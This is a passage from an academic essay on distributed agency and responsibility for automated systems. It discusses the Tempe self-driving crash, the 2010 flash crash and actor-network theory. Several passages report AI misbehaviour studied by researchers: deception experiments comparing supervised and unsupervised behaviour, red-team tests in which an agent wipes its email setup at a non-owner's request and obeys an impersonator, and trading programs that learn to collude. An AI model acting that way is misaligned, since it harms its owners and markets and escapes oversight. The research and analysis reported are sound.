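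Anicker and colleagues could reply that a later judgement can cover earlier conduct, as when a court convicts someone of an old murder. That is true, but the court needs evidence of what the defendant did at the time, and making him answerable doesn't provide it. Timaite and Castelle could say they have never denied that AI systems have effects, only that these effects should be called agency. If so, someone can worry about unsupervised systems without attributing agency to them.

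Timaite and Castelle could draw a better reply from their own grid. Control, design and anticipation are abilities, and a system could have them with nobody around. But if those abilities are part of agency, agency isn't only a status, and at least that part of it can increase.

This affects how they treat research on deception. In some experiments, researchers tell a language model that it wants something it can get only by deceiving somebody, and then report that it deceives. Timaite and Castelle compare these researchers to the witch-doctors of the Azande, a people of central Africa, who used divination to find the hidden agent behind a misfortune. In their view, the researchers have assumed the agency they claim to discover. This is a fair warning about experiments of that design, and about reading motives into a model's written reasoning. It doesn't apply to experiments that compare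 how a system behaves when it appears to be supervised with how it behaves when it doesn't. Researchers can make that comparison without deciding whether the system is an agent or deserves blame.

The attribution view is more helpful in explaining why nobody was watching the system. People who treat a system as a trustworthy assistant give it passwords and stop checking its work. They may also fail to check a system because they don't see it as an agent. Few people would think of supervising a program that recommends videos, which has no face or voice. Sociologists can study both habits before anything goes wrong, but someone will have to read the logs to find out what the system did while nobody was watching.

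## Who is held responsible when agency is spread out

Reading an AI system's logs may establish what it did, but not who should answer for it. The word "responsible" has several senses, and Latour's argument about the citizen and the gun supports only one of them.

Suppose a bakery's van hits a cyclist because its brakes fail on a wet road. The brakes, the rain, the mechanic who skipped an inspection and the manager who told him to hurry are all causally responsible, because each made a difference. Moral responsibility is narrower. It usually requires that someone knew or should have known about the danger and could have acted otherwise. The mechanic and the manager may therefore deserve blame, but the rain doesn't. Legal responsibility depends on the duties the law imposes. A court may order the bakery to pay even if its owners did nothing wrong, because many countries make employers liable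 for what their employees do at work.

ANT is about causal responsibility. It lists who and what contributed to an outcome, but to decide who must answer for it, we also need facts about what each person knew and controlled, and rules about what people owe one another.

### Too many people to blame, or none

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Sometimes investigators can solve this by patiently finding out who did what. The problem is harder if they find that each official did something small and fairly reasonable. Thompson still thought officials should answer as individuals for what they had contributed.

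The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) described a different problem, the responsibility gap. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. Neither can then fairly be blamed, and the machine can't be held responsible either.

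Whether people can be blamed for a learning system's mistakes depends largely on how specifically they must foresee the harm. A zookeeper can't predict which visitor a tiger will bite, but she knows that tigers bite. A company may not know which mistake its system will make next, but if it knows the system makes dangerous ones and releases it without precautions, that is enough for blame. Matthias's responsibility gap is more convincing when the whole kind of harm is new.

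Blame can also fall wrongly on the human nearest to a system, who barely controlled it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because it protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height had to take over without understanding what had gone wrong.

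### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras:

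| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", predicting that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
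| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, can no longer steer around her, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Starts to slow gently and sounds an alert | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

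The system detected Herzberg early enough, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. It therefore kept processing her as a new object and never identified her as crossing the road.

Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed gently and sounded an alert. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking as hard as the road allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the car's speed by more than half. The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but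 both were off by design whenever Uber's system was driving.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Managers could have checked the operators' behaviour on video, but the NTSB found that they rarely did. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which safety researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB considered Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of it.

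The agency named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

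The NTSB says it does not assign blame, and federal law bars using its reports in lawsuits for damages. But its ranking of causes is hard to explain on causal grounds alone. A second operator or the Volvo's own brakes might also have saved Herzberg. Vasquez's inattention comes first only if we already think watching the road was her job, which is a judgment about duty.

Things contributed too. On the central reservation, decorative bricks formed what looked like a footpath, while nearby signs told pedestrians not to cross. Akrich might have said that the bricks and the signs had conflicting scripts. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. We can accept that the bricks may have contributed to the crash without wanting to blame them.

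Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, but no Uber manager or engineer. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) reported in November that prosecutors had not decided whether to charge Vasquez. They charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

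Elish's idea fits this case only partly. Unlike the Air France pilots, Vasquez had a simple task and could have stopped the car with her foot, so she deserves some of the blame. But she did not write the one-second rule, switch off the Volvo's automatic braking or decide that one operator was enough. The main problem is that prosecutors charged nobody else. The case also shows that who gets punished is a poor guide to who had power, since the only person convicted had almost no say in how Uber designed and ran its tests.

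Tempe is also a poor example of Matthias's gap, because people at Uber chose the rules for braking and for discarding old records, and the car did not learn them on the road. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. A later repair doesn't prove that the earlier design was negligent, but the risks of removing the second operator and doing without the Volvo's brakes should have been fairly obvious at the time.

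### A wristband that learns

Responsibility is harder to assign when a system adapts to its user. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, discuss the case of a boy called Noah, which they constructed from two research projects on psychotherapy for young people. Noah learned to wash his hands carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the habit grew into a compulsion. Five years later, his therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance. When his stress rises, it gently prompts him to use the techniques he has learned for resisting the urge to wash.

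Kropp and Renner use the term "co-agency" for action that people and machines produce together. They point out that people, too, act automatically. Noah washes his hands without deciding to, while the wristband, which is meant to help him make conscious choices again, may adjust its own thresholds as it collects data.

They also distinguish accountability, which means answering for what has happened, from responsibility, which means being expected to make things go well in future. As a small child, Noah felt responsible for protecting his family from infection, although he lacked the knowledge and means to do so. Nobody could fairly have held him accountable if his sister had fallen ill.

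Suppose the wristband prompts Noah at the wrong moments, perhaps because its makers had little data on children, and his condition gets worse. Kropp and Renner think it is ineffective to assign responsibility to individual components of such a network, since sensors, algorithms, therapists, parents and a shortage of therapy places all shape the outcome. They instead offer seven guidelines, including that designers keep the system open to revision and continue checking its models, and that therapists remain able to judge a patient's progress without the sensor data. These precautions are sensible, but Noah's parents still wouldn't know whom to complain to. Kropp and Renner acknowledge that they have no definitive answer about how to organise responsibility.

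Their most useful observation is that certain people, not AI systems, authorise the introduction of AI. A clinic that approves a poorly tested wristband is responsible for approving it, however entangled the device later becomes with the boy's habits. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that responsibility cannot belong to separate actors. They also say that technology cannot change itself, but the wristband may adjust its own thresholds.

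### An owner, a stranger and two developers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied AI agents that could edit their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Other people, whom the study calls non-owners, could also message it.

In one test, someone other than the owner asked an AI agent to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its email account. After she agreed, it wiped the email setup on its own machine. The owner had to reinstall the setup, but the secret email was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

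Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault. They suggest the non-owner who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the software that gave the agent wide permissions, and the company that trained the model. They don't choose among these, and say that psychology, philosophy and law approach the question differently. But they had already said they were using "responsibility" to mean the responsibility of people and institutions, so the agent shouldn't be on the list.

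More than one party can be at fault, so the rest of the list is less puzzling than it looks. If a bank leaves its vault open and a thief walks in, customers can blame both the thief and the bank. In the same way, a non-owner who knowingly gets an agent to damage someone else's account is to blame for the damage, and a developer may also be to blame for making it so easy. The researchers set out to cause failures, so in most of their cases somebody asked for the harmful act, and the study reveals less about harm that nobody asked for.

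The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could not reliably tell their owners from other people, and one obeyed a researcher who was impersonating its owner. If nobody can establish afterwards who gave an instruction, a court will struggle to hold the right person liable, whatever its theory of responsibility. Shapira and colleagues want builders and deployers to at least state clearly what human oversight exists, what it can plausibly achieve and how it might still fail.

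### Harm that arises between machines

In *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), the criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli applies ANT to harm that AI agents cause by interacting with one another. He takes from Latour the idea that things change what people intend, and argues that criminologists should treat AI agents as participants in society, not just as tools. On his account, a crime can emerge from a whole network of agents without any person having intended it.

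Campedelli distinguishes two ways this kind of harm can arise. Criminals may build agents to commit fraud together, in which case investigators can look for the people who built them. Or agents designed for lawful purposes may develop harmful behaviour as they adapt to one another. His examples include pricing algorithms in the German petrol market that learned to keep prices high. He thinks such cases create a "liability gap", because it is hard to trace the harm to a user, owner or programmer.

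This is a better example of Matthias's problem than the Tempe crash, because a petrol station's owner might not have intended or even noticed the collusion. But the owner chose to use the software, kept the extra money and could have switched it off. Part of the gap comes from competition law, which in the United States and the European Union mainly prohibits agreements between rivals. Two programs can adapt to each other's prices without any agreement. Legislators could make companies liable for the effects of their pricing software without deciding whether the software has agency.

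ANT is less useful for deciding guilt, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, and ANT's minimal definition of an actor doesn't include one. Campedelli acknowledges that AI has no legal personhood and doesn't propose to put agents on trial.

Campedelli suggests, as a deliberate provocation, that AI agents could police other agents and intervene when their behaviour looked dangerous. Antivirus software already does something similar. These police agents might catch collusion faster than human inspectors, but they would also make mistakes, and somebody would have to answer for those. Campedelli warns that the police agents could also become tools of surveillance and abuse.

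### A fourth kind of societal actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would go further and recognise some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They count an entity as an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass it. They say this recognition is based on how AI systems function in society, and doesn't make them persons or imply that they are conscious. Their test, like the theory that agency is a status people grant, depends on how others treat the system.

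Brey's traffic light seems to pass this test, since drivers plan around it, treat a red light as a decision and can't easily avoid it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also list qualities that a traffic light lacks, such as opacity and the ability to combine information from millions of people. These qualities make a system influential and hard to understand, but they aren't a reason to hold it responsible.

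They compare their proposal with the way the law came to treat companies as actors. But treating a company as an actor is useful to an injured person because a company has money to pay damages and managers who can be questioned in court, and an AI system has neither. They acknowledge that AI systems can't explain their failures, promise to reform or rebuild trust without human help.

One of their examples is the algorithm that the British government used to assign school grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government dropped it and used teachers' assessments instead. The students needed ministers who could reverse the decision. If the government had described the algorithm as a separate actor, ministers would have had another excuse for refusing.

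Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues still want to hold ministers and companies responsible. They propose that organisations deploying AI should have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people it affects, and that independent bodies should have the power to demand evidence. They also suggest barring AI from decisions such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. All these rules would bind people and institutions, so they would work just as well without a fourth actor.

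### What a court or regulator could do

The four proposals have more to say about preventing harm than about what should follow it:

| Proposal | What a regulator would do beforehand | What a court would do after a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Kropp and Renner | Require systems that people can revise, check and do without | No rule for deciding who is liable, though the people who authorised the system are a natural place to start |
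| Shapira and colleagues | Require clear statements of human oversight, and reliable ways to identify who is giving instructions | Left open between the owner, the person who made the request and the developers |
| Campedelli | Test agents before release and monitor them, perhaps with other agents | Pursue the people who build agents for crime, with no settled answer for harm that nobody designed |
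| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Impose duties on deployers, create oversight bodies and bar AI from some decisions | Left to future work, with no-fault compensation as one possibility |

None of them calls for courts to punish machines. They also make little progress beyond Matthias on the hardest question, which is who should be liable when an adaptive system causes harm that nobody intended.

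Some legal systems already have a rule for cases where several wrongdoers cause one injury. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the others. Spreading causal responsibility across more contributors therefore doesn't reduce what each may owe the victim, and it gives the victim more parties to sue.

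Blame doesn't divide neatly among contributors either. If two people together push a car off a cliff with someone inside, each is fully guilty of the killing. Formal measures can give each contributor a degree of causal responsibility, but that degree is not a share of guilt. Uber's bad decisions don't make Vasquez's lapse less serious, nor are they harmless just because an attentive operator might have made up for them.

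Sometimes there may be nobody to blame. Suppose the wristband's makers tested it thoroughly, the clinic followed good advice, and Noah was harmed by a reaction that no one could reasonably have expected. Matthias would then be right about moral responsibility. But a legislature could make the manufacturer pay under strict liability, which doesn't require fault, or set up a fund to compensate patients. Strict liability gives the manufacturer a reason to look for dangers that nobody else has noticed. A fund gives it much less reason to do so, unless the manufacturer's contributions rise with the harm its products cause.

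A regulator can act before anyone is injured. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars on public roads. Each application would include a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and experts would review it. Under such a rule, Uber would have had to explain, before it sent Vasquez out alone, how it would keep her watching the road and what the car would do if she looked away.

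## Automated trading as a test case

A modern exchange brings together thousands of trading programs owned by rival firms, whereas the Tempe crash involved one car, one operator and one company. The exchange records which accounts were on each side of every trade, so investigators can later work out who did what, sometimes second by second. Sociologists influenced by ANT have studied these markets since the late 1990s, so the idea of distributed agency should work here if it works anywhere.

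### How a market calculates

In *Economic markets as calculative collective devices*, Callon and Muniesa (2005) thought that people in markets do calculate, but with a great deal of help. Economists often assume that buyers and sellers calculate in their heads, while some sociologists reply that people mostly follow habit and hardly calculate at all.

Callon and Muniesa described the market as a whole as a device that calculates compromises over what goods are worth, and they examined the roles of goods, agents and exchanges in it. For example, a shopper who wants cheap coffee can compare packets because someone has already given them weights and prices. She also needs a tool for comparing them, such as a label with the price per kilo, and the shop needs rules and equipment for turning her choice into a sale.

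STS scholars often call such an arrangement of people, devices, rules and money an assemblage. They mean that how it acts depends on how it is put together, so changing one rule can change what happens even if nobody's wishes change. For example, when several orders offer the same price, many exchanges fill the earliest first, so a trader who is a thousandth of a second faster gets the sale. If the exchange divided each sale among everyone offering that price, being first would be worth much less.

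### A formula on the trading floor

An economist's formula can also be part of the assemblage. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) studied one at the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973. That same year, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a way to calculate what an option should cost. A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a set price on or before a set date.

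Their argument starts from a way of cancelling risk. A trader who has sold a call loses money if the share goes up. If she also holds the right number of shares, and keeps adjusting that number, her gains on the shares offset her losses on the option. A position without risk should earn the same as a safe loan, and only one option price makes this true. For an option that can be used only on its final date, on a share that pays no dividend, the price is:

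C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, K the set price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate. N gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given value. The remaining input, σ, is volatility, a measure of how much the share price swings in a year. Traders have to estimate volatility but can look up the other inputs. With interest at 5 per cent, a three-month option to buy a $100 share for $100 should cost about $4.62 if volatility is 20 per cent and $6.58 if it is 30 per cent.

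The formula fitted market prices badly at first. *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, an Athenarium essay on the study, quotes an early estimate that call options were "maybe 30-40 percent overvalued". As the example shows, a trader who expected bigger price swings could have considered similar prices fair.

Black sold printed sheets of theoretical prices, which traders carried onto the floor. They sold options that looked expensive compared with the sheets and bought those that looked cheap, which pushed prices towards the formula's. Trading conditions also came closer to what the formula assumes. For example, it assumes that trading costs nothing, and trading became cheaper when US regulators abolished fixed brokers' commissions in 1975. The formula also made the exchange respectable. Burton Rissman, the exchange's former counsel, said that people stopped seeing options as "speculation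 or gambling". By 1986, prices of options on share indices typically differed from the formula's by less than 1 per cent.

MacKenzie and Millo call this performativity: an economic theory helps to bring about what it describes. The fit ended with the crash of 19 October 1987. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie 2006) reports that the Dow Jones average of leading shares fell 22.6 per cent that day, and futures on the S&P 500, a broader index, fell 29 per cent. In a later article, reposted by Today in the Markets, MacKenzie wrote that such falls were extremely unlikely under the formula's assumptions and that the formula had probably made them worse. Investors had used it for portfolio insurance, which required them to sell more futures as prices fell. This was sensible for a few investors but became dangerous when many did it.

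The economist Mark Rubinstein had tested the formula by using it in reverse to calculate the volatility implied by each option's market price. Options on the same asset with the same expiry date should all imply the same volatility, whatever their strike price. They roughly did before the crash, but afterwards options that protected against a large fall cost more than the formula predicted, a pattern traders call the volatility skew.

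Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, compared modern option prices with nineteenth-century ones and found similar patterns in both, including the skew. Price levels did move much closer to the model, but the main change came as soon as the exchange opened, when few traders can have been using the formula. Gathering many competing traders in one place may therefore have improved the fit more than the sheets did. Brisset goes further and argues that the 1987 crash proves the formula never became self-fulfilling.

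So the formula probably changed what people were willing to pay, but it affected prices less than the 1986 figure suggests. MacKenzie and Millo acknowledge that performativity has limits. A follower of Callon could correctly reply that the new exchange was also part of the assemblage, but this doesn't answer the interesting question of how much the formula contributed.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

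The best-documented case of machines trading with one another is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on it that September. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that was then worth about $50,000.

Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. A mutual fund group set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* cites the *New York Times* in identifying the group as Waddell & Reed. The program's sales target was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

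Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding large positions for long. The table lists the sequence of events in New York time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund group's program starts selling. High-frequency traders buy, and build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. The price falls about 3 per cent |
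| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1 per cent of the morning's level. The exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then rises |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture change hands for one cent |
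| About 2:51 | The fund group's program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the fall |

The regulators compared the trading at 2:45 to a game of hot potato, with high-frequency traders rapidly passing contracts among themselves. The fund group's program sold more when volume rose, even though high volume no longer meant that anyone wanted to keep the contracts. Under the 9 per cent rule, 27,000 trades required roughly 2,400 more sales, although the high-frequency traders had bought a net total of only about 200 contracts.

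In the last half-second before the pause, the price fell 12.75 points on sales of just 1,100 contracts. Almost half of that drop happened within five thousandths of a second, as the falling price triggered stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a given level. The exchange's software was designed to halt trading for five seconds if waiting stop orders would have moved the price by more than six points. During the halt, people and programs could still enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting in the orders that led to the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its account.

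Shares also had safeguards, but they worked less well. CME Group reports that the New York Stock Exchange switched Accenture to a slower form of trading at 2:46:10, but brokers' systems sent orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Accenture's share price fell to one cent more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover. The E-mini traded on only one exchange, so traders could not avoid its pause by sending orders elsewhere.

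In 1987, the rescue depended on people who knew one another. According to MacKenzie, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange was still $400 million short on the morning after the crash. Leo Melamed, who had built up the exchange's trade in financial futures, telephoned the bank that was owed the money. The bank's chairman happened to walk into the room and agreed to let the exchange open, with three minutes to spare. Nobody could have made such a call during the worst fifteen seconds of the 2010 crash. The people who most influenced those seconds had done so earlier, when they chose the figures of six points and five seconds.

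### Which explanation fits best

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said that "there was no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) pointed to nervous markets, disappearing buyers, a large automated sale and traders who spread the shock to other markets. A list of causes like this could be drawn up for almost any accident, so a better way to compare the explanations is to check whether each supposed cause was also present on days without a crash.

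According to the joint report, the same seller had made a sale at least as large in the previous twelve months without causing a crash. That time it used human traders as well as several programs, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May, its program sold about 35,000 contracts while prices were falling and the remaining 40,000 afterwards, mostly while prices were rising. The same instruction therefore had very different effects before and after the trading pause.

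High-frequency programs were also trading that day. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini transaction during the main trading hours of that day and the three days before. High-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. Slides for the study, also titled *The Flash Crash*, concluded that these traders did not cause the crash. But unchanged behaviour can still be dangerous when conditions change, as when a driver keeps to his usual speed on an icy road.

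Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the short-term traders together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the seller wanted to sell. E-mini traders had no duty to keep buying, and each firm had a good reason to limit its losses. No firm could have absorbed the sale alone.

The arrangement therefore explains the crash better than any one person, program or firm. The evidence for this is fairly strong, though the joint report relied partly on an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent. The explanation is useful because it identifies connections that people could have changed. The most important connection was between a program that sold in proportion to volume and traders who could create volume without buying much.

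That connection can also be traced to a decision by somebody at the fund group, or at the broker whose program it used, to let the program sell at any price. A simple instruction to stop after a fall of 2 per cent would probably have prevented much of the damage. We can accept that no single party caused the crash and still think the decision was careless.

### The trader in Hounslow

Nearly five years later, British police arrested a man whom the joint report had not mentioned. Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in Hounslow, in west London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. On 6 May, his program kept up to about $200 million of sell orders in the market, at times more than a fifth of all visible sell orders, and moved them whenever the price came near. He made about $879,000 that day.

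Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and forfeited about $12.8 million. In 2020, after he helped the authorities, a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Sarao. The jury could not agree, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019.

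The CFTC said that Sarao had contributed to the order imbalance that led to the crash. This is possible, because a large volume of sell orders can deter buyers. But he switched his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. The economist Eric Aldrich, the law professor Joseph Grundfest and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin later analysed the full record of orders. They thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, and found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data.

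The case is awkward for ANT's minimal definition of an actor. High-frequency traders also cancel most of their orders, legitimately, because prices change. A spoof order can look identical on the screen to an honest order that a trader later cancels, and can have the same effect on other traders' programs. The legal difference is what the person intended when placing the order. Congress did not specifically ban spoofing until July 2010, after the crash.

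So the penalties did not match each party's part in causing the crash. Sarao could be punished because he had deceived people, whatever his share in the crash. Regulators brought no case against the fund group over a sale that probably did more to cause it. After the crash, officials also decided who would bear the losses from prices the assemblage had produced. The Nasdaq exchange announced that it would cancel trades more than 60 per cent away from the market price, so a shareholder who had sold at 61 per cent below it got the shares back, while one who had sold at 59 per cent below it bore the loss.

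### Who profits from speed

MacKenzie spent much of the next decade studying high-frequency trading, and published *Trading at the Speed of Light* in 2021. He describes firms competing over billionths of a second. The price of share-index futures, which trade near Chicago, often changes just before share prices change on the exchanges' computers in New Jersey. Signals travel faster through air than through glass fibre, so firms built chains of microwave towers between the two sites.

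Some programs "make" markets by posting prices at which they will buy or sell. Others "take" those prices, and the fastest can do so just before a slower firm updates them. Kirilenko and colleagues' findings fit this account. On the three days before the crash, when high-frequency traders were net buyers in one second, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for at least twenty seconds.

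The money goes to identifiable parties, including the fastest firms and the companies that sell them connections. Small physical changes can redirect it. The exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second so that IEX can update certain prices before fast traders exploit them. Traders call this a speed bump. Like Latour's speed bump, it affects people whether or not they agree with its purpose, but here the purpose is disputed, because every delay that protects one trader costs another money.

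The same technology has also had different effects in different markets. In a 2021 article, MacKenzie and three colleagues asked why high-frequency trading had come to dominate trading in shares but not in government bonds. Their answer was largely that the big banks that deal in bonds had kept a market structure that suited them, helped by governments that depend on those banks to buy new debt. Fast machines were available to both markets, so speed alone cannot explain the difference.

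When trading in Chicago moved from pits to screens, some people both lost and gained. The exchange's members traded face to face in the pits, and many resisted automation. In 1997 the exchange introduced the E-mini, a small contract designed for screens, which grew until the pits emptied. But the members also owned the exchange, and they became shareholders when it sold shares to the public in 2002. Many who lost their livelihood as traders made a fortune as owners. Clerks who had worked beside them but owned no membership lost their livelihood and got nothing in return. Automation caused a lasting loss of influence here, on a small scale, and who came out of it well depended largely on ownership.

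MacKenzie has since turned to online advertising, where programs auction the ad space on a web page while the page loads. MacKenzie's *Curriculum Vitae*, updated in April 2026, lists a 2025 book on the subject with Koray Caliskan and a 2026 paper on how to regulate Google's advertising business. Google runs an exchange and also supplies tools to both buyers and sellers. No high-frequency trader had such a position in the E-mini in 2010, so an account of the E-mini market as many firms reacting to one another would not apply to online advertising.

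### Trading programs that learn

The programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. Researchers have since studied programs that work out their own strategies. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put learning programs into a simulated market. They set each program to maximise its own profit and gave it no way to communicate with the others. The programs still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, and all earned more as a result.

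The programs learned to trade with restraint by two routes. When prices were not very noisy, a program could detect from the price that another had traded too aggressively, and it responded by trading aggressively for a while, which made restraint profitable. When prices were noisier, no program could detect this. Each sometimes lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck, lowered its estimate of that strategy and rarely tried it again. Because they all learned in the same way, they all became too cautious. Dou and colleagues call the second route artificial stupidity.

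The arrangement explains the result of this experiment very well, since changing the amount of noise changed how the programs came to collude. But in a real market the extra profit would go to the firms that ran the programs, much as it went to the petrol stations in Campedelli's example, and other investors would pay for it.

Large language models may be easier to direct. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) set up a simulated stock market in which models placed orders and explained their reasons. The models kept to the roles he gave them, such as buying undervalued shares or following trends, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. He warned, however, that similar instructions could make many models trade in the same direction at once. Portfolio insurers did this in 1987 with one formula, but they knew they were using it. Investors who ask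 a model for independent advice may not know how many others have asked the same model.

Both studies used simulations that leave out much of what mattered in Chicago, including the exchange's safeguards, bankers who could refuse credit and officials who could cancel trades. The studies are better evidence of how such programs could go wrong together than of how often this will happen.

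## Whether spreading agency hides the owners

When trading in Chicago moved to screens, the members of the exchange kept their stake in it, while the clerks were left with nothing. A sociologist could describe in detail how the E-mini emptied the trading pits without mentioning this. Critics of ANT think such omissions are typical. They argue that if an outcome always belongs to a whole arrangement, the arrangement's owners become one item on a long list. This complaint goes back to about 1990, and a recent form of it is Timaite and Castelle's worry that companies will use talk of agents to avoid liability. If the critics are right, the third answer about AI helps owners by making them hard to see.

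### People who never get into the study

Langdon Winner, who told the story of the low bridges on Long Island, criticised technology studies in general in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He mainly targeted the social construction of technology, an approach Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker developed in the 1980s. They explained a design by finding the social groups that cared about it and showing how those groups came to agree. In their best-known case, daring young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle for its speed and risk, while other people thought it unsafe. Racing cyclists laughed at the air-filled tyre until riders using it began to win races.

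Winner objected that scholars using this method find only people who already have a say and overlook those who must live with a technology but cannot influence it. If powerful people keep a choice off the agenda, there is no controversy to study. He also thought these scholars were much more interested in where technologies came from than in what they did to people afterwards, and had no standard for judging the results.

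A study of software that replaces call-centre staff could easily go wrong in this way. The researcher might interview the vendor and attend meetings with the managers who bought the software, but never meet the staff because nobody invited them to those meetings.

Winner named Latour and Callon among the scholars he meant, but his criticisms fit some ANT work better than others. Brey, who starts from Winner's critique in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, treats ANT as a separate variety from strong and mild social constructivism. Akrich can't be accused of ignoring consequences, since she travelled to Africa to find out what solar lighting kits did for people whom the designers had never consulted. Callon is more vulnerable, since his fishermen appear mainly through their delegates until they dredge up the young scallops. Winner was right about standards. *What has become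 of critique* quotes Latour reversing Marx's line to say that social scientists have already changed the world and the point is to interpret it.

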